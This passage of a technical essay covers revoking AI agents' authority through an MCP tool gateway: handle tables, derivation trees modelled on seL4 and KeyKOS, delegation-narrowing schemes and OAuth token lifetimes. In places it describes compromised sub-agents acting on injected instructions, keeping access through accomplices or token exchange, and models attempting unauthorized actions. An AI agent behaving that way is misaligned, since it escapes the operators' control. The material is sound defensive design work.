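Identifiers in a tool's own data are harder to wrap, and an output schema is only of limited help. One of MCP's own examples is a tool that lists users, and its schema has three string fields, `id`, `name` and `email`. A person can see which one is the identifier, but the gateway can't be sure because nothing in the schema marks it. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could let servers mark the fields that hold handles. That would save a lot of work, but under MCP, clients already shouldn't trust a tool's annotations unless they trust the server, and any handle in a field the server failed to mark would leak.

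For now, somebody has to write a rule for each tool. A rule for the results of `open_branch` could look like this:

```
repo.open_branch, result:
    branch_id      handle; allows read, commit, start_tests, open_review
    branch_name    data
    created_at     data
    anything else  remove
```

The last line makes the gateway remove any new field the repository's developers add, such as `latest_job_id`, until somebody extends the rule. Under a more permissive rule, the agent would receive a real job identifier. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, includes a check that compares each tool's schema with a stored copy and reports any changes, so the operator would know that a rule may be out of date.

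The same identifier often appears twice in one result, because tools that return structured data should also return it as text for older clients. In MCP's shopping-basket example, the data contains `"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"` and the text reads "Created basket bsk_a1b2c3". If the gateway replaces only the field, the model can still read the real identifier in the text. When the text is an exact copy of the data, the gateway can rebuild the text from the edited data. When the text is a sentence, the gateway can search it for the original identifier and replace that too. This works for `bsk_a1b2c3` but not for pull request 42, because the number 42 may appear in the text for other reasons.

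The gateway can leave the number 42 visible, since anyone could guess it and the developer will want to see it. As long as the merge tool accepts only handles, the agent can discuss pull request 42 without being able to merge it. For cases where the developer's instructions mention a pull request by number, the gateway could offer a lookup tool that takes a number and returns a handle, and limit which numbers it accepts. But if a task ID works as a bearer token, the gateway must never show the real one.

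### Links that work for anyone

A signed download link is a web address that includes its own proof of permission. Until the link expires, anyone who has it can fetch the file without an account or going through the gateway. A test log might well end with such a link to the full output. The gateway can block the link, fetch the file for the agent, or accept the leak.

Blocking means searching the text for links and either removing them or withholding the whole result. Microsoft's draft scans for credentials, personal information and web addresses with sensitive-looking data in their parameters. A signed link could match that last pattern. The draft blocks the entire response by default, so the agent would then lose the log as well as the link.

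Scanning also misses things. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) rates security controls partly by whether a unit test could prove that they work. It gives low confidence to filtering tool output for prompt injection, because fixed rules cannot keep up with the many ways to phrase an instruction. By the same standard, replacing a `taskId` field is a strong control, while searching prose for secrets is a weak one. Scanning for signed links is somewhat stronger than searching for secrets, because links from a known storage service have a fixed format that a test can cover. But an unfamiliar service may use another format, and a text scanner would miss a link in a screenshot.

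The second option preserves both the log and the ability to revoke. The gateway keeps the real link, gives the agent a resource handle such as `h_t9Rw…`, and downloads the file when the agent asks to read it. After a revocation, the gateway refuses those requests. This option takes more machinery because large files now pass through the gateway. It also breaks scripts that expect an ordinary web address.

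It also creates a confused deputy. An attacker could put a link to an internal company address in a log and have the gateway fetch a page that the agent could not reach. To prevent a similar danger, MCP's rules for schemas that refer to outside addresses forbid fetching them automatically. If software offers fetching as an option, the rules recommend that it use a list of approved hosts, or at least reject private network addresses, and that it limit the time and size of each fetch. A gateway that fetches links should follow the same precautions, preferably with the list of approved hosts.

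Accepting the leak can be reasonable when the link is read-only, expires within minutes and leads to a file the agent was already allowed to read. The agent could have downloaded the file before the revocation and kept a copy, so the link adds little. This reasoning does not apply to an upload link or a link whose contents change, because both give the agent something it could not have saved earlier.

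The sensible policy for most gateways is to fetch links from services the operator knows, block upload links, and accept short-lived read-only links where fetching would use too many resources. Anything the gateway doesn't recognize will leak under any policy, but the operator can limit the damage by denying agents any network access except through the gateway.

### What existing designs do

Microsoft's draft shows how far a filtering gateway is from a membrane. The first of its two stages checks a call against lists of denied and allowed tools, asks for approval if the tool is sensitive, and applies a rate limit. The function that makes this decision returns only whether to allow the call and why. Because it cannot return changed arguments, it could not turn a local handle back into a real identifier.

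The second stage scans the result and can return edited content, so a developer could add wrapping there. But the editing that Microsoft describes replaces dangerous text with a redaction marker, which, unlike a handle, can't be exchanged for the original later. The draft has a function called `wrap_mcp_server`, but it only combines a server's configuration with policy settings such as the lists of allowed and denied tools.

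Other projects have some of the missing parts. mcpkit's *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores* describes a library that stores the state behind explicit handles, but the store belongs to the tool server, so it does not give a gateway control over handles from other vendors. PORTICO issues revocable handles with epochs when it grants access under a written task contract. A gateway membrane would also have to create handles from any references that appear in results.

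A filtering gateway may be enough for many deployments. It could end a session by refusing every call that carries the session's token. If the agents had no other route to the servers, the branch and job handles would stop working too, without any table or rules.

The table is worth maintaining when identifiers can be used outside the session that obtained them. In the running example, the sub-agent has its own connection to the repository server, so it could still use a real branch identifier over that connection even if the gateway refused its calls. It could also use a task ID it had saved to disk, if the server accepts the ID from any caller. A second session may also share the gateway's account, and its agent could find the branch identifier in a log and continue committing. With the table, both agents have only `h_x7Kq…`, which the repository server does not recognize and which has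 no row in the second session's table.

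## How does revocation reach sub-agents?

Changing the session's epoch disables every handle at once, which suits a developer who wants to cancel the whole task but not one who wants to stop a single agent. Suppose the testing sub-agent has read a log containing an attacker's instructions and has begun making strange commits, while the coordinator is still doing useful work. Both agents hold the branch handle `h_x7Kq…`, so the gateway can't disable it for the tester without disabling it for the coordinator too, and the tester therefore needs its own handle. The gateway also needs a record of which handles came from which, so that it can find everything the tester went on to obtain. The operating-system kernel seL4 keeps such a record for capabilities, called a capability derivation tree.

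### Copying and revoking in seL4

seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of C, and programs need a capability for almost everything they ask of it. The kernel stores capabilities in slots, and a program refers to a capability by the address of its slot. The seL4 manual describes four operations that add to the tree:

- **Retype** turns raw memory into new objects and produces the original capability to each.
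- **Copy** makes a second capability to the same object.
- **Mint** also makes a second capability, which can have fewer rights than its source. It can attach a badge too, a label that tells the receiver of a message which client sent it.
- **Mutate** moves a capability to another slot and can reduce its rights on the way, without leaving a copy behind.

If a program asks for more rights than the source capability has, the kernel silently grants only the rights of the source.

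Not every copy becomes a child of the capability it came from. An original capability can have one level of derived capabilities below it, and a copy of a derived capability becomes its sibling. There are two exceptions. A copy of a raw-memory capability is always a child. Capabilities to message channels get one extra level, because the kernel treats a newly badged capability as another original. If the repository were a message channel in seL4, the tree might look like this:

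```
repository channel, no badge              gateway
└─ repository channel, session's badge    coordinator
   ├─ copy                                tester
   └─ copy of the tester's copy           tester's helper
```

Deleting a capability removes it from one slot and usually has no other effect, but deleting the last capability to an object destroys the object. Revoking a capability leaves it in place and deletes everything below it in the tree, whichever program holds it. If the coordinator revokes from its own capability, the tester and the helper lose access and the coordinator keeps it. If the tester revokes from its own capability, nothing happens, because the helper's copy is beside the tester's in the tree, not below it.

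A gateway shouldn't adopt seL4's tree unchanged, because agents can delegate to any depth and each should be able to withdraw what it gave. Every copy therefore has to go below its source in the tree. seL4 can also empty a slot in another program, but a gateway can't erase a handle string from a model's context, so it has to mark the handle as invalid in its own table.

According to the manual, a revocation can stop halfway if it destroys the thread carrying it out or deletes the slot that holds the capability being revoked. Similarly, a coordinator agent that revokes its own session could lose the authority to finish the revocation, so the gateway should carry it out instead.

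### How KeyKOS revokes without a tree

KeyKOS, a capability operating system that went into production in 1983, has no such tree. It calls capabilities keys. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, explains that a program can duplicate any key it holds and pass the copy on. KeyKOS revokes access by destroying whatever the keys point to.

Storage in KeyKOS comes from objects called space banks. A bank can create subbanks, so a department that has bought a megabyte might receive a bank with keys to 256 pages. Shapiro (2005), in *Revocation terminology*, explains that destroying a bank reclaims its storage and severs every capability to anything in it, so KeyKOS doesn't need to trace copies of those capabilities. A server that implements a single object can finish by destroying its own bank, which cuts off all its clients.

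That is too blunt for a server with many objects, such as a repository with many branches. According to Shapiro, such a server usually puts a wrapper, which is again the caretaker, in front of the object and destroys the wrapper later. The two techniques work well together. If an operator built the tester, its test job and the wrapper around its branch from one subbank, destroying the subbank would destroy all three. Anyone the tester had given the wrapped branch to would also lose access to it, but the branch itself would survive because it is stored elsewhere.

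When a KeyKOS program calls another and waits, the kernel creates a resume key that the recipient uses to reply. Hardy (1985), in *KeyKOS Architecture*, reports that using a resume key turns every copy of it into a null key. A server can also tell its clients apart by an 8-bit field in each key. It could refuse all messages with a particular value, though the field can distinguish only 256 groups of clients.

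A gateway can imitate space banks only for resources it hosts. If the tester runs in the operator's sandbox, destroying the sandbox ends the tester's loop and removes its local files, but does not affect a job on the repository vendor's machines. Destroying storage also loses more than seL4's revocation does, because it destroys the work stored there, including logs the developer may need to find out what went wrong.

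### The session as a tree

To build a derivation tree, the gateway adds a column to its handle table for each row's parent. When the coordinator passes the branch to the tester, it now asks the gateway for a new handle:

```
delegate(parent, holder, operations):
    if parent is not usable: fail with "revoked"
    if operations is not a subset of parent.operations:
        fail with "not permitted"
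    add a row with parent's real target and this holder,
        these operations and this parent
```

The tester receives `h_c5Wn…`, which permits everything the coordinator's handle does except opening a review. Handles returned by a call go below the handle the agent used to make it.

```
session, epoch 7
├─ repo.open_branch              coordinator
│  └─ h_x7Kq…  branch            coordinator
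│     └─ h_c5Wn…  branch         tester
│        └─ h_m2Vd…  test job    tester
│           └─ h_t9Rw…  log      tester
├─ mail.send                     coordinator
└─ deploy.release                coordinator
```

The diagram omits tools such as `repo.commit`, which do nothing without a branch handle. The developer first revokes `h_c5Wn…` and everything below it, which cuts off the tester, and cancels the whole session ten minutes later.

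| Handle | After revoking the tester | After revoking the session |
|---|---|---|
| `repo.open_branch` | Works | Dead |
| `h_x7Kq…` (coordinator's branch) | Works | Dead |
| `h_c5Wn…` (tester's branch) | Dead | Dead |
| `h_m2Vd…` (test job) | Dead | Dead |
| `h_t9Rw…` (log) | Dead | Dead |
| `mail.send` | Works | Dead |
| `deploy.release` | Works | Dead |

Revoking the tester also leaves the coordinator unable to read the test results, because the tester held the only handles to the test job and its log. The gateway still has the real task ID in the dead row and can use it to cancel the job or issue the coordinator a new handle.

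### Marking, checking and nesting

A gateway can disable a subtree in three ways. It can mark every handle in the subtree as dead, as seL4 does when it deletes each descendant. It can mark only the top handle as dead and check all of a handle's ancestors whenever an agent uses that handle. Or it can put a separate membrane around each sub-agent, inside the membrane of the agent that started it.

| Method | Writes to revoke the tester | Writes to revoke the session | Flags to read when the tester opens the log |
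|---|---|---|---|
| Mark all descendants | 3, one per handle in the subtree | 7, one per handle | 1 |
| Check all ancestors | 1 | 1 | 6, one per level of the tree |
| One membrane per sub-agent | 1 | 1 | 2, one per level of agents |

Marking requires little work per call but makes revocation slow, since the work of revoking grows with the size of the subtree. Also, while the gateway is still marking the tester's handles, a `start_tests` call may return and add a new job under an already-marked handle. Unless the gateway checks the parent in the same step as it adds the row, the new job handle escapes revocation.

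Checking ancestors closes that gap, because a new handle under a revoked parent is revoked from the start. Revocation takes one write, however large the tree is. But every call needs a longer check, and the tree can become surprisingly deep. If a server returns search results in pages, and each page contains the handle for the next, then page 500 has about 500 ancestors. The gateway can avoid this by putting all the pages directly below the search tool. It must also keep the rows for revoked handles as long as any descendant remains, or treat a missing ancestor as revoked.

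With nested membranes, the overhead depends only on how deeply sub-agents are nested. The log is five levels below the session in the tree but only two membranes deep. In a handle table, nesting means giving each sub-agent its own epoch. Each of the tester's rows records both the tester's epoch and the session's, and a call goes through only if both are current. This resembles Redell's chain of links.

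Nested epochs seem the best default for a tool gateway, because an agent can easily collect hundreds of handles, while a new level of agents appears only when an agent starts another. The weakness is that an epoch disables everything a sub-agent holds. To withdraw only the tester's branch while leaving the tester some other tool, the gateway still needs a flag on the individual row and a record of what came from that row.

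### Narrowing authority at each step

Revoking a subtree is enough only if nothing in it has more authority than the handle at its top. Three designs for agents, all published in 2026, enforce this limit in different ways.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a monitor that sits outside the model and keeps a table of capabilities. Each capability has a holder, a purpose, a remaining delegation depth, and at most one parent. It also lists the labels of the data it covers, the operations it permits and the sinks, or destinations, that the data may reach. An agent can create a capability for another agent only if the parent is active and the new grant satisfies five conditions:

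```
purpose(child)     is within       purpose(parent)
labels(child)      is a subset of  labels(parent)
operations(child)  is a subset of  operations(parent)
sinks(child)       is a subset of  sinks(parent)
depth(child)       is less than    depth(parent)
```

A slash in a purpose string marks a narrower purpose, so `contract.summarize/format` falls within `contract.summarize`. In the paper's example, an orchestrator may read, transform and transmit a confidential contract, with the user and an internal destination as its sinks. It creates a formatter that may transform and transmit, but only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an external web address to the formatter's sinks, the monitor refuses to create the capability.

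When a capability is revoked, DelegateGuard marks it and all its descendants. It also allows an action only if all the capability's ancestors are active. This overlap is useful because many agent frameworks queue work, and a worker may run after somebody has cancelled the task that created it.

Tran-Truong and colleagues cancelled the orchestrator's task in each of five workflows, such as sorting email and writing up a customer record, and then had the worker attempt a transmission that had been legitimate before the cancellation. A static allowlist permitted all five transmissions because the destinations were still on the list, and a monitor that tracked only where labelled data could flow also permitted all five. DelegateGuard denied all five. A filter that blocked any output containing the secret stopped them too, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate transmissions in a separate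 check.

The test has only five cases, and its outcome follows almost directly from the rules, since an allowlist has no place to record that a task is over. It is better evidence that the code meets its specification than that it would withstand a determined attacker. Such a rule is still needed, because two small open models both followed most of the malicious instructions, inserted into their context, to act after revocation. The monitor also enforces any grant it receives, however broad. Its tree records delegations rather than references, so when the tester's call returns a new job, DelegateGuard doesn't issue a capability for it, and a gateway would still need a handle table.

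*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps part of the tree in the credentials. A policy engine signs a short-lived token for one action on one resource and binds it to an agent and a session. To delegate the token, the agent signs a new one for the recipient, with the same action and resource. The new token's call budget and expiry can't exceed the parent's, and its remaining delegation depth must be smaller. For example, the tester could receive a token to commit to the branch, but nobody could turn it into permission to send mail.

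When the tester presents its token, AgentCap's gateway walks up the chain from leaf to root. At each hop it checks three things:

1. The signature of the agent that delegated the token.
2. That the token is no broader than a snapshot of its parent, taken at the moment of delegation.
3. That nobody has revoked it.

At the root it checks the policy engine's own signature. It repeats the full walk every time. This is ancestor checking with cryptography added. The signatures prove who granted what without a call to the issuer, but they can't show whether somebody has since revoked the grant, so the gateway still has to check current records. For a single gateway with its own table, the signatures add little to revocation.

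In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to increase delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The tests covered the narrowing rule and the binding to sessions, but didn't cancel a parent and then try its child's token. (AgentCap can also revoke an agent's tokens automatically when a trust score falls.)

The narrowing rule compares each child only with its own parent, so by itself it doesn't prevent a coordinator with a budget of one payment from giving three sub-agents a budget of one payment each. A gateway should deduct what a parent gives away from the parent's own budget, or count every payment against a shared total.

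*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) centers on budgets. The infrastructure calculates a sub-agent's scope as the overlap between its parent's scope and its own role, so the parent never requests it. A sub-agent can't gain resources, actions or kinds of data that its parent lacks, and it inherits every combination forbidden to its parent, possibly with more added. Six ceilings, including those on irreversible actions and computing cost, can't rise along the chain. A sub-agent also inherits how much of each budget its parent has already used, so a parent can't escape a limit by starting a new sub-agent. The implementation gave the expected answer in all 99 scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps, admitting 23 actions and denying 76. Muruaga designed the scenarios, so the results show that the code follows the model.

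| | DelegateGuard | AgentCap | Bounded Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a sub-agent can receive | A subset of the parent's purpose, data labels, operations and sinks | The same action on the same resource | The overlap of the parent's scope and its own role |
| Response to a request for too much | Refuses it | Rejects it as malformed | Grants only the overlap |
| Revocation check on each use | Every ancestor | Every token in the chain | Not among its six conditions |

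Narrowing complements revocation but can't replace it. A tester that may only commit to one branch can still commit after the developer wants it to stop. Muruaga's model also requires checks involving several sub-agents to happen one at a time, which matters for revocation. Suppose no session may both read confidential files and send external mail. If the gateway checks one sub-agent's read and another's email at the same moment, both can pass. Similarly, when a delegation and a revocation arrive together, the gateway has to process them in a definite order.

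That rule also depends on a history of what the session's agents have done. Revoking the tester must not erase the tester's actions from that history, because the tester may already have passed a confidential file to the coordinator.

### Authority from two parents

A tree gives each handle one parent, but an agent can receive the same authority from two sources. Suppose the coordinator lets the tester use the branch, and the gateway later grants the tester the same access directly, on the developer's instructions. If the developer then revokes the coordinator's access, the tester should keep its own only because of the direct grant.

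A list of who can currently use the branch is the same in both cases. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* how much such a list leaves out. In a line of agents where each has granted access to the next, any agent may also have granted access directly to one further down. These shortcuts don't change current access, since every agent already has it, but each can affect who keeps access after a revocation. With N agents below the root, there are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts. Ten agents therefore have 45 possible shortcuts and 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible histories, which all give the same current access but call for different decisions later.

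Recording 45 shortcuts takes only 45 bits, so storage is not the obstacle. A gateway has to record who granted each right to whom, because a list of current permissions doesn't show which ones depend on a revoked grant. For each right, the memory needed by a system of N agents grows in proportion to N without revocation, to N² with unrestricted delegation, and to N log N if each agent can have only one parent. The single-parent rule saves memory but prevents an agent from holding the same right through a second, independent grant.

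Choi and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of revocation. Persistent revocation removes only the specified grant. Grants made by an agent that has lost its authority stay on record and become active again if the agent regains it. Cascading revocation deletes those grants too. A session gateway should use cascading revocation, for the same reason that its epoch never goes backwards. If the developer restores the tester after fixing the problem, the helpers that the tester started while following an attacker's instructions shouldn't come back with it.

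The gateway should keep the tree and ignore the models' notes when deciding what to allow, because experiments suggest that a coordinator can't reliably keep track of permissions, even those it delegated itself. In one of the paper's experiments, two open models, Qwen and Gemma, read a series of grants and revocations in batches and kept notes. They then had to decide whether an action was still allowed, in 96 pairs of cases, and a pair counted only if both answers were right. Working from their own notes, Qwen got 57 pairs right and Gemma 61. With an exact record of the grants, they got 94 and 88. In another experiment, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions when the authorization check was only advisory, and all eight went ahead. When the check was binding, Qwen again made eight attempts, and the gate blocked them all.

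The simplest way for a gateway to handle a second grant is to issue a second handle. The tester then holds `h_c5Wn…` from the coordinator and another handle to the same branch from the gateway. Each handle has one parent, and revoking one does not affect the other. Choi and colleagues use a similar arrangement in their benchmark, where each grant record has a single parent but an agent can hold several records. When one handle fails, the agent has to try the other, which models can do if the error message includes that instruction.

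A handle can also have two parents because the call that created it used two handles. If the tester starts a job with a branch handle and a handle to private test data, the job depends on both. The safe rule is then the reverse, and the job handle should stop working when either parent does. A developer who withdraws the test data presumably doesn't want the job's logs to keep exposing it. The gateway should therefore record every handle used in the call and check all of them. DelegateGuard's single-parent capabilities can't express this directly.

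### Sharing sideways

Suppose the coordinator has also started a writer, a sub-agent that drafts the release notes, and the tester sends its log handle to the writer in a message. If the gateway lets any agent in the session use any row, the writer can read the log immediately. Revoking `h_t9Rw…` with the rest of the tester's subtree would also cut off the writer, because both agents use the same row.

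If each agent has its own epoch, the gateway has to take the epoch from the row, not from the agent making the call. Otherwise the writer, whose own epoch is still current, could keep using a handle it got from a compromised tester.

AgentCap binds authority to its holder instead. Agents can send each other any message, but an agent outside the chain of delegation can't use any authority a message contains. In a gateway that did the same, the tester would have to ask for a delegation, which would add a row for the writer below the tester's own. This takes an extra step but produces a much better record of who had access to what.

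If the writer should keep access to the log after the developer revokes the tester's access, the coordinator, or the gateway on its behalf, should make the grant so that the new row sits outside the tester's subtree. Under seL4's rules, a copy of a derived capability would automatically be placed outside that subtree, beside the tester's copy. That would be a poor default for agents, because a compromised tester could keep its access by giving a copy to an accomplice before anyone noticed.

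Binding handles to holders doesn't stop the tester from acting as a go-between. The writer can ask the tester to read the log and send back the text, or to make a commit. The tester can no longer do this once the gateway revokes it, but the writer keeps any text it has received. Tran-Truong and colleagues included attacks in which one worker put secret data in shared memory and another tried to send it out. Even after reading the data, the second worker could send it only to destinations its own capability allowed.

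### Outliving the parent

A coordinator may finish, crash or run out of context while the tester is still waiting for results, so the gateway has to treat the end of a program separately from the end of its authority. If the coordinator finishes normally and the developer still wants the test results, the gateway can retire the coordinator. The coordinator's own handles then stop working, but its rows still count as active when the gateway checks the tester's ancestors. seL4 similarly distinguishes deleting from revoking, since deleting one capability need not disturb the copies below it.

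If the developer cancels the coordinator, the gateway should revoke the whole subtree. A crash is harder to classify. The operator could let the tester continue briefly while the framework restarts the coordinator, and revoke everything if the restart fails.

If each agent has a single epoch, retiring the coordinator requires a separate flag, because raising its epoch would disable the tester too. AgentCap's expiry rule causes a related problem because a child token can't outlast its parent. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds. If repository tokens were equally short-lived, the tester would need dozens of new ones to follow a 20-minute job, and a coordinator that had already finished could not supply them. Longer-lived tokens would solve this, but more access would remain after it was no longer needed. A gateway can instead renew the tester's access for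 as long as the session is active.

None of this works if the coordinator owns the root of the session's tree. If the gateway holds the root for the developer, the developer can always cancel what remains of the session, including a tester whose coordinator disappeared an hour ago.

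## Why do OAuth tokens keep working after a session is revoked?

Revoking a session changes the gateway's table, but the servers behind the gateway never read it. A server that requires authorization checks an access token, a credential the caller presents with each request. If the tester has its own token for the repository server, it can keep committing after the developer has cancelled everything, because the token hasn't changed.

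### What a service checks

OAuth is a widely used framework for issuing access tokens, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on a draft of version 2.1. An authorization server issues the tokens, after asking the user for approval where necessary, and a resource server accepts them. In MCP's *Authorization* (2026), the tool server is the resource server, and the client that presents the token is part of the agent's software. MCP clients send access tokens as bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A client may also have a refresh token, which it sends to the authorization server to get a new access token when the old one expires.

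A service can check an access token in two main ways, depending on the token's type. A self-contained token includes details such as the user, permissions, intended service and expiry time, and is usually signed by the authorization server. The service verifies the signature and reads the details without contacting that server. A reference token is a string that points to a record at the authorization server. The service sends the string there to check whether the token is still active, which is called introspection.

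Suppose the tester holds a self-contained token and the developer cancels the session at 10:25. At 10:26 the tester sends a commit. The repository server verifies that the token's signature is genuine, that it names this server, and that it has not expired. The cancellation changed a record that the server doesn't check, so the commit succeeds.

Logging out can also leave tokens valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) lists logging out as one occasion when a client can send a separate request to cancel its tokens.

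### Fifty-five minutes of access

The delay can grow when one token is used to obtain another. In a procedure called token exchange, a client sends the authorization server one token and receives a different one, perhaps with narrower permissions or for another service. A coordinator could use this to get a token for a sub-agent:

| Time | Event | Tokens that work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The coordinator receives token A, valid for one hour | A |
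| 10:20 | The coordinator exchanges A for token B, also valid for one hour, and gives B to the tester | A and B |
| 10:25 | The developer cancels the session | A and B |
| 11:00 | A expires | B |
| 11:20 | B expires | None |

If a server issues a token at time *t* with lifetime *L*, and the session ends at time *e*, the token stays valid for another *t + L − e*. For B, this is 10:20 plus 60 minutes, minus 10:25, or 55 minutes. For A, it is 35 minutes. A token from an exchange just before the cancellation would stay valid for almost the full hour.

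B's expiry at 11:20 ends the access only if nobody has exchanged B for another token. The authorization server has to validate any token it receives for exchange, but B will still pass if the server has no record of the cancellation. The tester could exchange B at 11:15 for a token that lasts until 12:15, and then repeat the process. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues also warn in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) that if the server doesn't authenticate its clients, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

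### What links an exchanged token to the original

RFC 8693, a Proposed Standard (the entry level of the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards track), requires very little connection between A and B. Jones and colleagues call the exchange "a one-time event" that creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens. The authorization server may consider A's expiry when it sets B's. If it gave B only the 40 minutes that A had left, both would expire at 11:00, but the standard doesn't require this.

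The exchange normally leaves A valid, so there are now two tokens to revoke. Jones and colleagues say it may be desirable for revoking one token to revoke the other, but they leave this to each implementation. The server can also issue a refresh token along with B. Jones and colleagues expect this to be unusual when a client swaps one temporary credential for another, but they allow it when the client needs access after the original credential has become invalid, for example because the user is offline. An agent that works overnight fits this case, and its refresh token could extend its access far beyond 11:20.

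B can include an `act` claim, which records who is acting for whom. Here, it could record that the tester was acting for the developer, with the coordinator earlier in the chain. This helps an investigator, but the claim was written at 10:20, so it can't show that the developer withdrew the authority at 10:25.

Some products can revoke exchanged tokens along with the original. Thales' *OAuth Token Exchange* describes a platform that records each exchanged token as a child of the token it came from, in effect building a derivation tree. Revoking the original token or ending the session invalidates the whole chain, while revoking an exchanged token invalidates only that token and anything derived from it. The platform can do this because it issues both the original and the exchanged tokens. However, a service that checks only signatures would still accept an exchanged token even after it is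 revoked.

### Revocation and introspection

The standard way to cancel a token early is to send it to the authorization server's revocation address, which Lodderstedt and colleagues defined in RFC 7009, another Proposed Standard. Servers that implement it must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also revoke the access tokens based on the same authorization grant (the permission the user originally gave). When a client revokes an access token, the server may also revoke the refresh token but doesn't have to.

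Services differ in which tokens a revocation cancels. According to Resend's *Revoke Token*, clients can't revoke an access token individually, but revoking the refresh token ends every token under the grant. If two agent sessions shared one grant there, a gateway couldn't cancel one session's tokens without cutting off the other. MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens* says that revoking an access or refresh token also revokes the associated token, but warns that servers may accept revoked tokens for a short time while the change spreads.

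RFC 7009 provides for revocation to cascade to other tokens within the same grant, but it doesn't settle whether an exchanged token belongs to the original grant. A gateway therefore can't rely on the cascade reaching B. In *Authorization revocation*, Chen and Su (2026) put the problem somewhat too strongly when they object that RFC 7009 has no cascade, so that sub-agents' tokens stay valid after the upstream agent loses access.

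Only the client that received a token can revoke it this way. If the tester is registered as a separate client and B was issued to it, neither the coordinator nor the gateway can revoke B. A successful response also doesn't prove that the request revoked a working token, because the server gives the same response when the token was already invalid. A gateway that sent the wrong string would still get a success response.

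Even a successful revocation has no immediate effect on a service that checks only the token's signature. The authorization server has a record that B is revoked, but the repository server doesn't. Introspection lets a service check with the authorization server whether a token is active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015; RFC 7662, also a Proposed Standard) specifies how to do this and requires the authorization server's response to account for any revocation.

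Services may cache the answer to avoid a query on every call. If the repository server caches it for one minute and last sent a query at 10:24:50, it will accept B until 10:25:50, even if the authorization server revokes B at 10:25. Richer notes that highly sensitive systems can turn caching off, but this increases traffic. Introspection also works only if the authorization server is notified of the cancellation. If the developer presses stop in the agent application and the application doesn't revoke B, the answer will still be "active".

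### Short lifetimes and tokens tied to a key

Short token lifetimes work even at services that never contact the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends them to limit the damage from leaked tokens. With five-minute tokens, the last one issued before 10:25 would stop working by 10:30. But if the tester holds the refresh token, it can keep getting new tokens after the cancellation, so short lifetimes help only if the gateway or the authorization server can stop the renewals.

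The Model Context Protocol also requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients (those that can't keep credentials secret). Rotation replaces a refresh token when the client uses it. This helps protect against theft, but a tester that is still running would receive the replacement.

A sender-bound token is tied to a cryptographic key, and the caller must prove that it holds the key. RFC 8705 and RFC 9449 each specify a way to do this. Someone who finds such a token in a log can't use it without the key, but the tester can because it has both. If the gateway held the only copy of the key, it could make the token useless at 10:25 by destroying the key, even at a service that checked only the signature, expiry and proof of possession. If someone had already exchanged the token for one bound to another key, destroying the first key would not disable the new token.

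### Telling services that a session has ended

Another system can notify a service of a revocation without waiting for the service to ask. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of those events. The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced both as Final Specifications on 16 September 2025. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes a "session revoked" event, which can identify a session directly or by its user, device and organization.

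The event can also include the time of the revocation. In one of the specification's examples, the message is dated 168 seconds after the revocation it reports. A repository server that received such a message could use the revocation time to look for commits it should have refused.

The event stops a token from working only if the repository server subscribes to such events, matches the session to the tokens it accepts, and then refuses those tokens. The server couldn't recognize a session name that the gateway made up unless it had recorded the name earlier. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale describe the events as passing between cooperating systems, and that cooperation may be difficult to arrange for agents. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that authorization in MCP may span several services and organizations.

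A separate profile for making CAEP products work together is unfinished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group agreed on 15 September 2026 to make corrections and restart the review.

Companies can also control MCP access through the identity provider that employees use to log in. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains that the provider signs a short-lived statement that a user may reach a particular server, and the client exchanges it for "an ordinary access token". According to Model Context Protocol, an administrator can then withdraw access from one console. This prevents the client from exchanging statements for new tokens, but an access token it already has can remain valid for as long as any other.

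Applied to the example, the measures have these effects on B:

| Measure | When the tester's token B stops working |
|---|---|
| None | 11:20 |
| The authorization server limits B to A's remaining lifetime | 11:00 |
| The coordinator revokes A, and the server does not cascade | 11:20 |
| The authorization server revokes B at 10:25, and the service caches introspection for one minute | By 10:26 |
| Tokens last five minutes, and renewal stops at 10:25 | By 10:30 |
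| B is tied to a key that the tester keeps | 11:20 |
| The service receives a "session revoked" event | When the service acts on it |

### Drafts for global revocation and agents

The proposals below would fill some of the gaps, but they are Internet-Drafts, not standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's tokens. The authorization server would have to revoke every refresh token and make the user log in again before issuing new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens, but this is optional because it may be infeasible for self-contained tokens. Parecki mentions one aid, a compressed list of token statuses that services could check, which was itself a draft at the time.

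The proposal suits a stolen account better than a cancelled agent, because using it to cancel one agent would log the developer out everywhere and interrupt their other agents. A success response means only that revocation has begun, and a notice of completion is optional. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026.

The drafts about agents address the problem more directly. In *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, Sweeney (2026) combines existing mechanisms to hide the underlying OAuth tokens from agents and make revocation cascade in real time. Sweeney also notes that a gateway would need a standard way to authorize the use of a credential without showing it to the agent, and that this standard is missing. Of the current drafts, this one most resembles a membrane. It dates from July 2026 and expires on 29 January 2027. Chen and Su's April draft expires on 29 October 2026.

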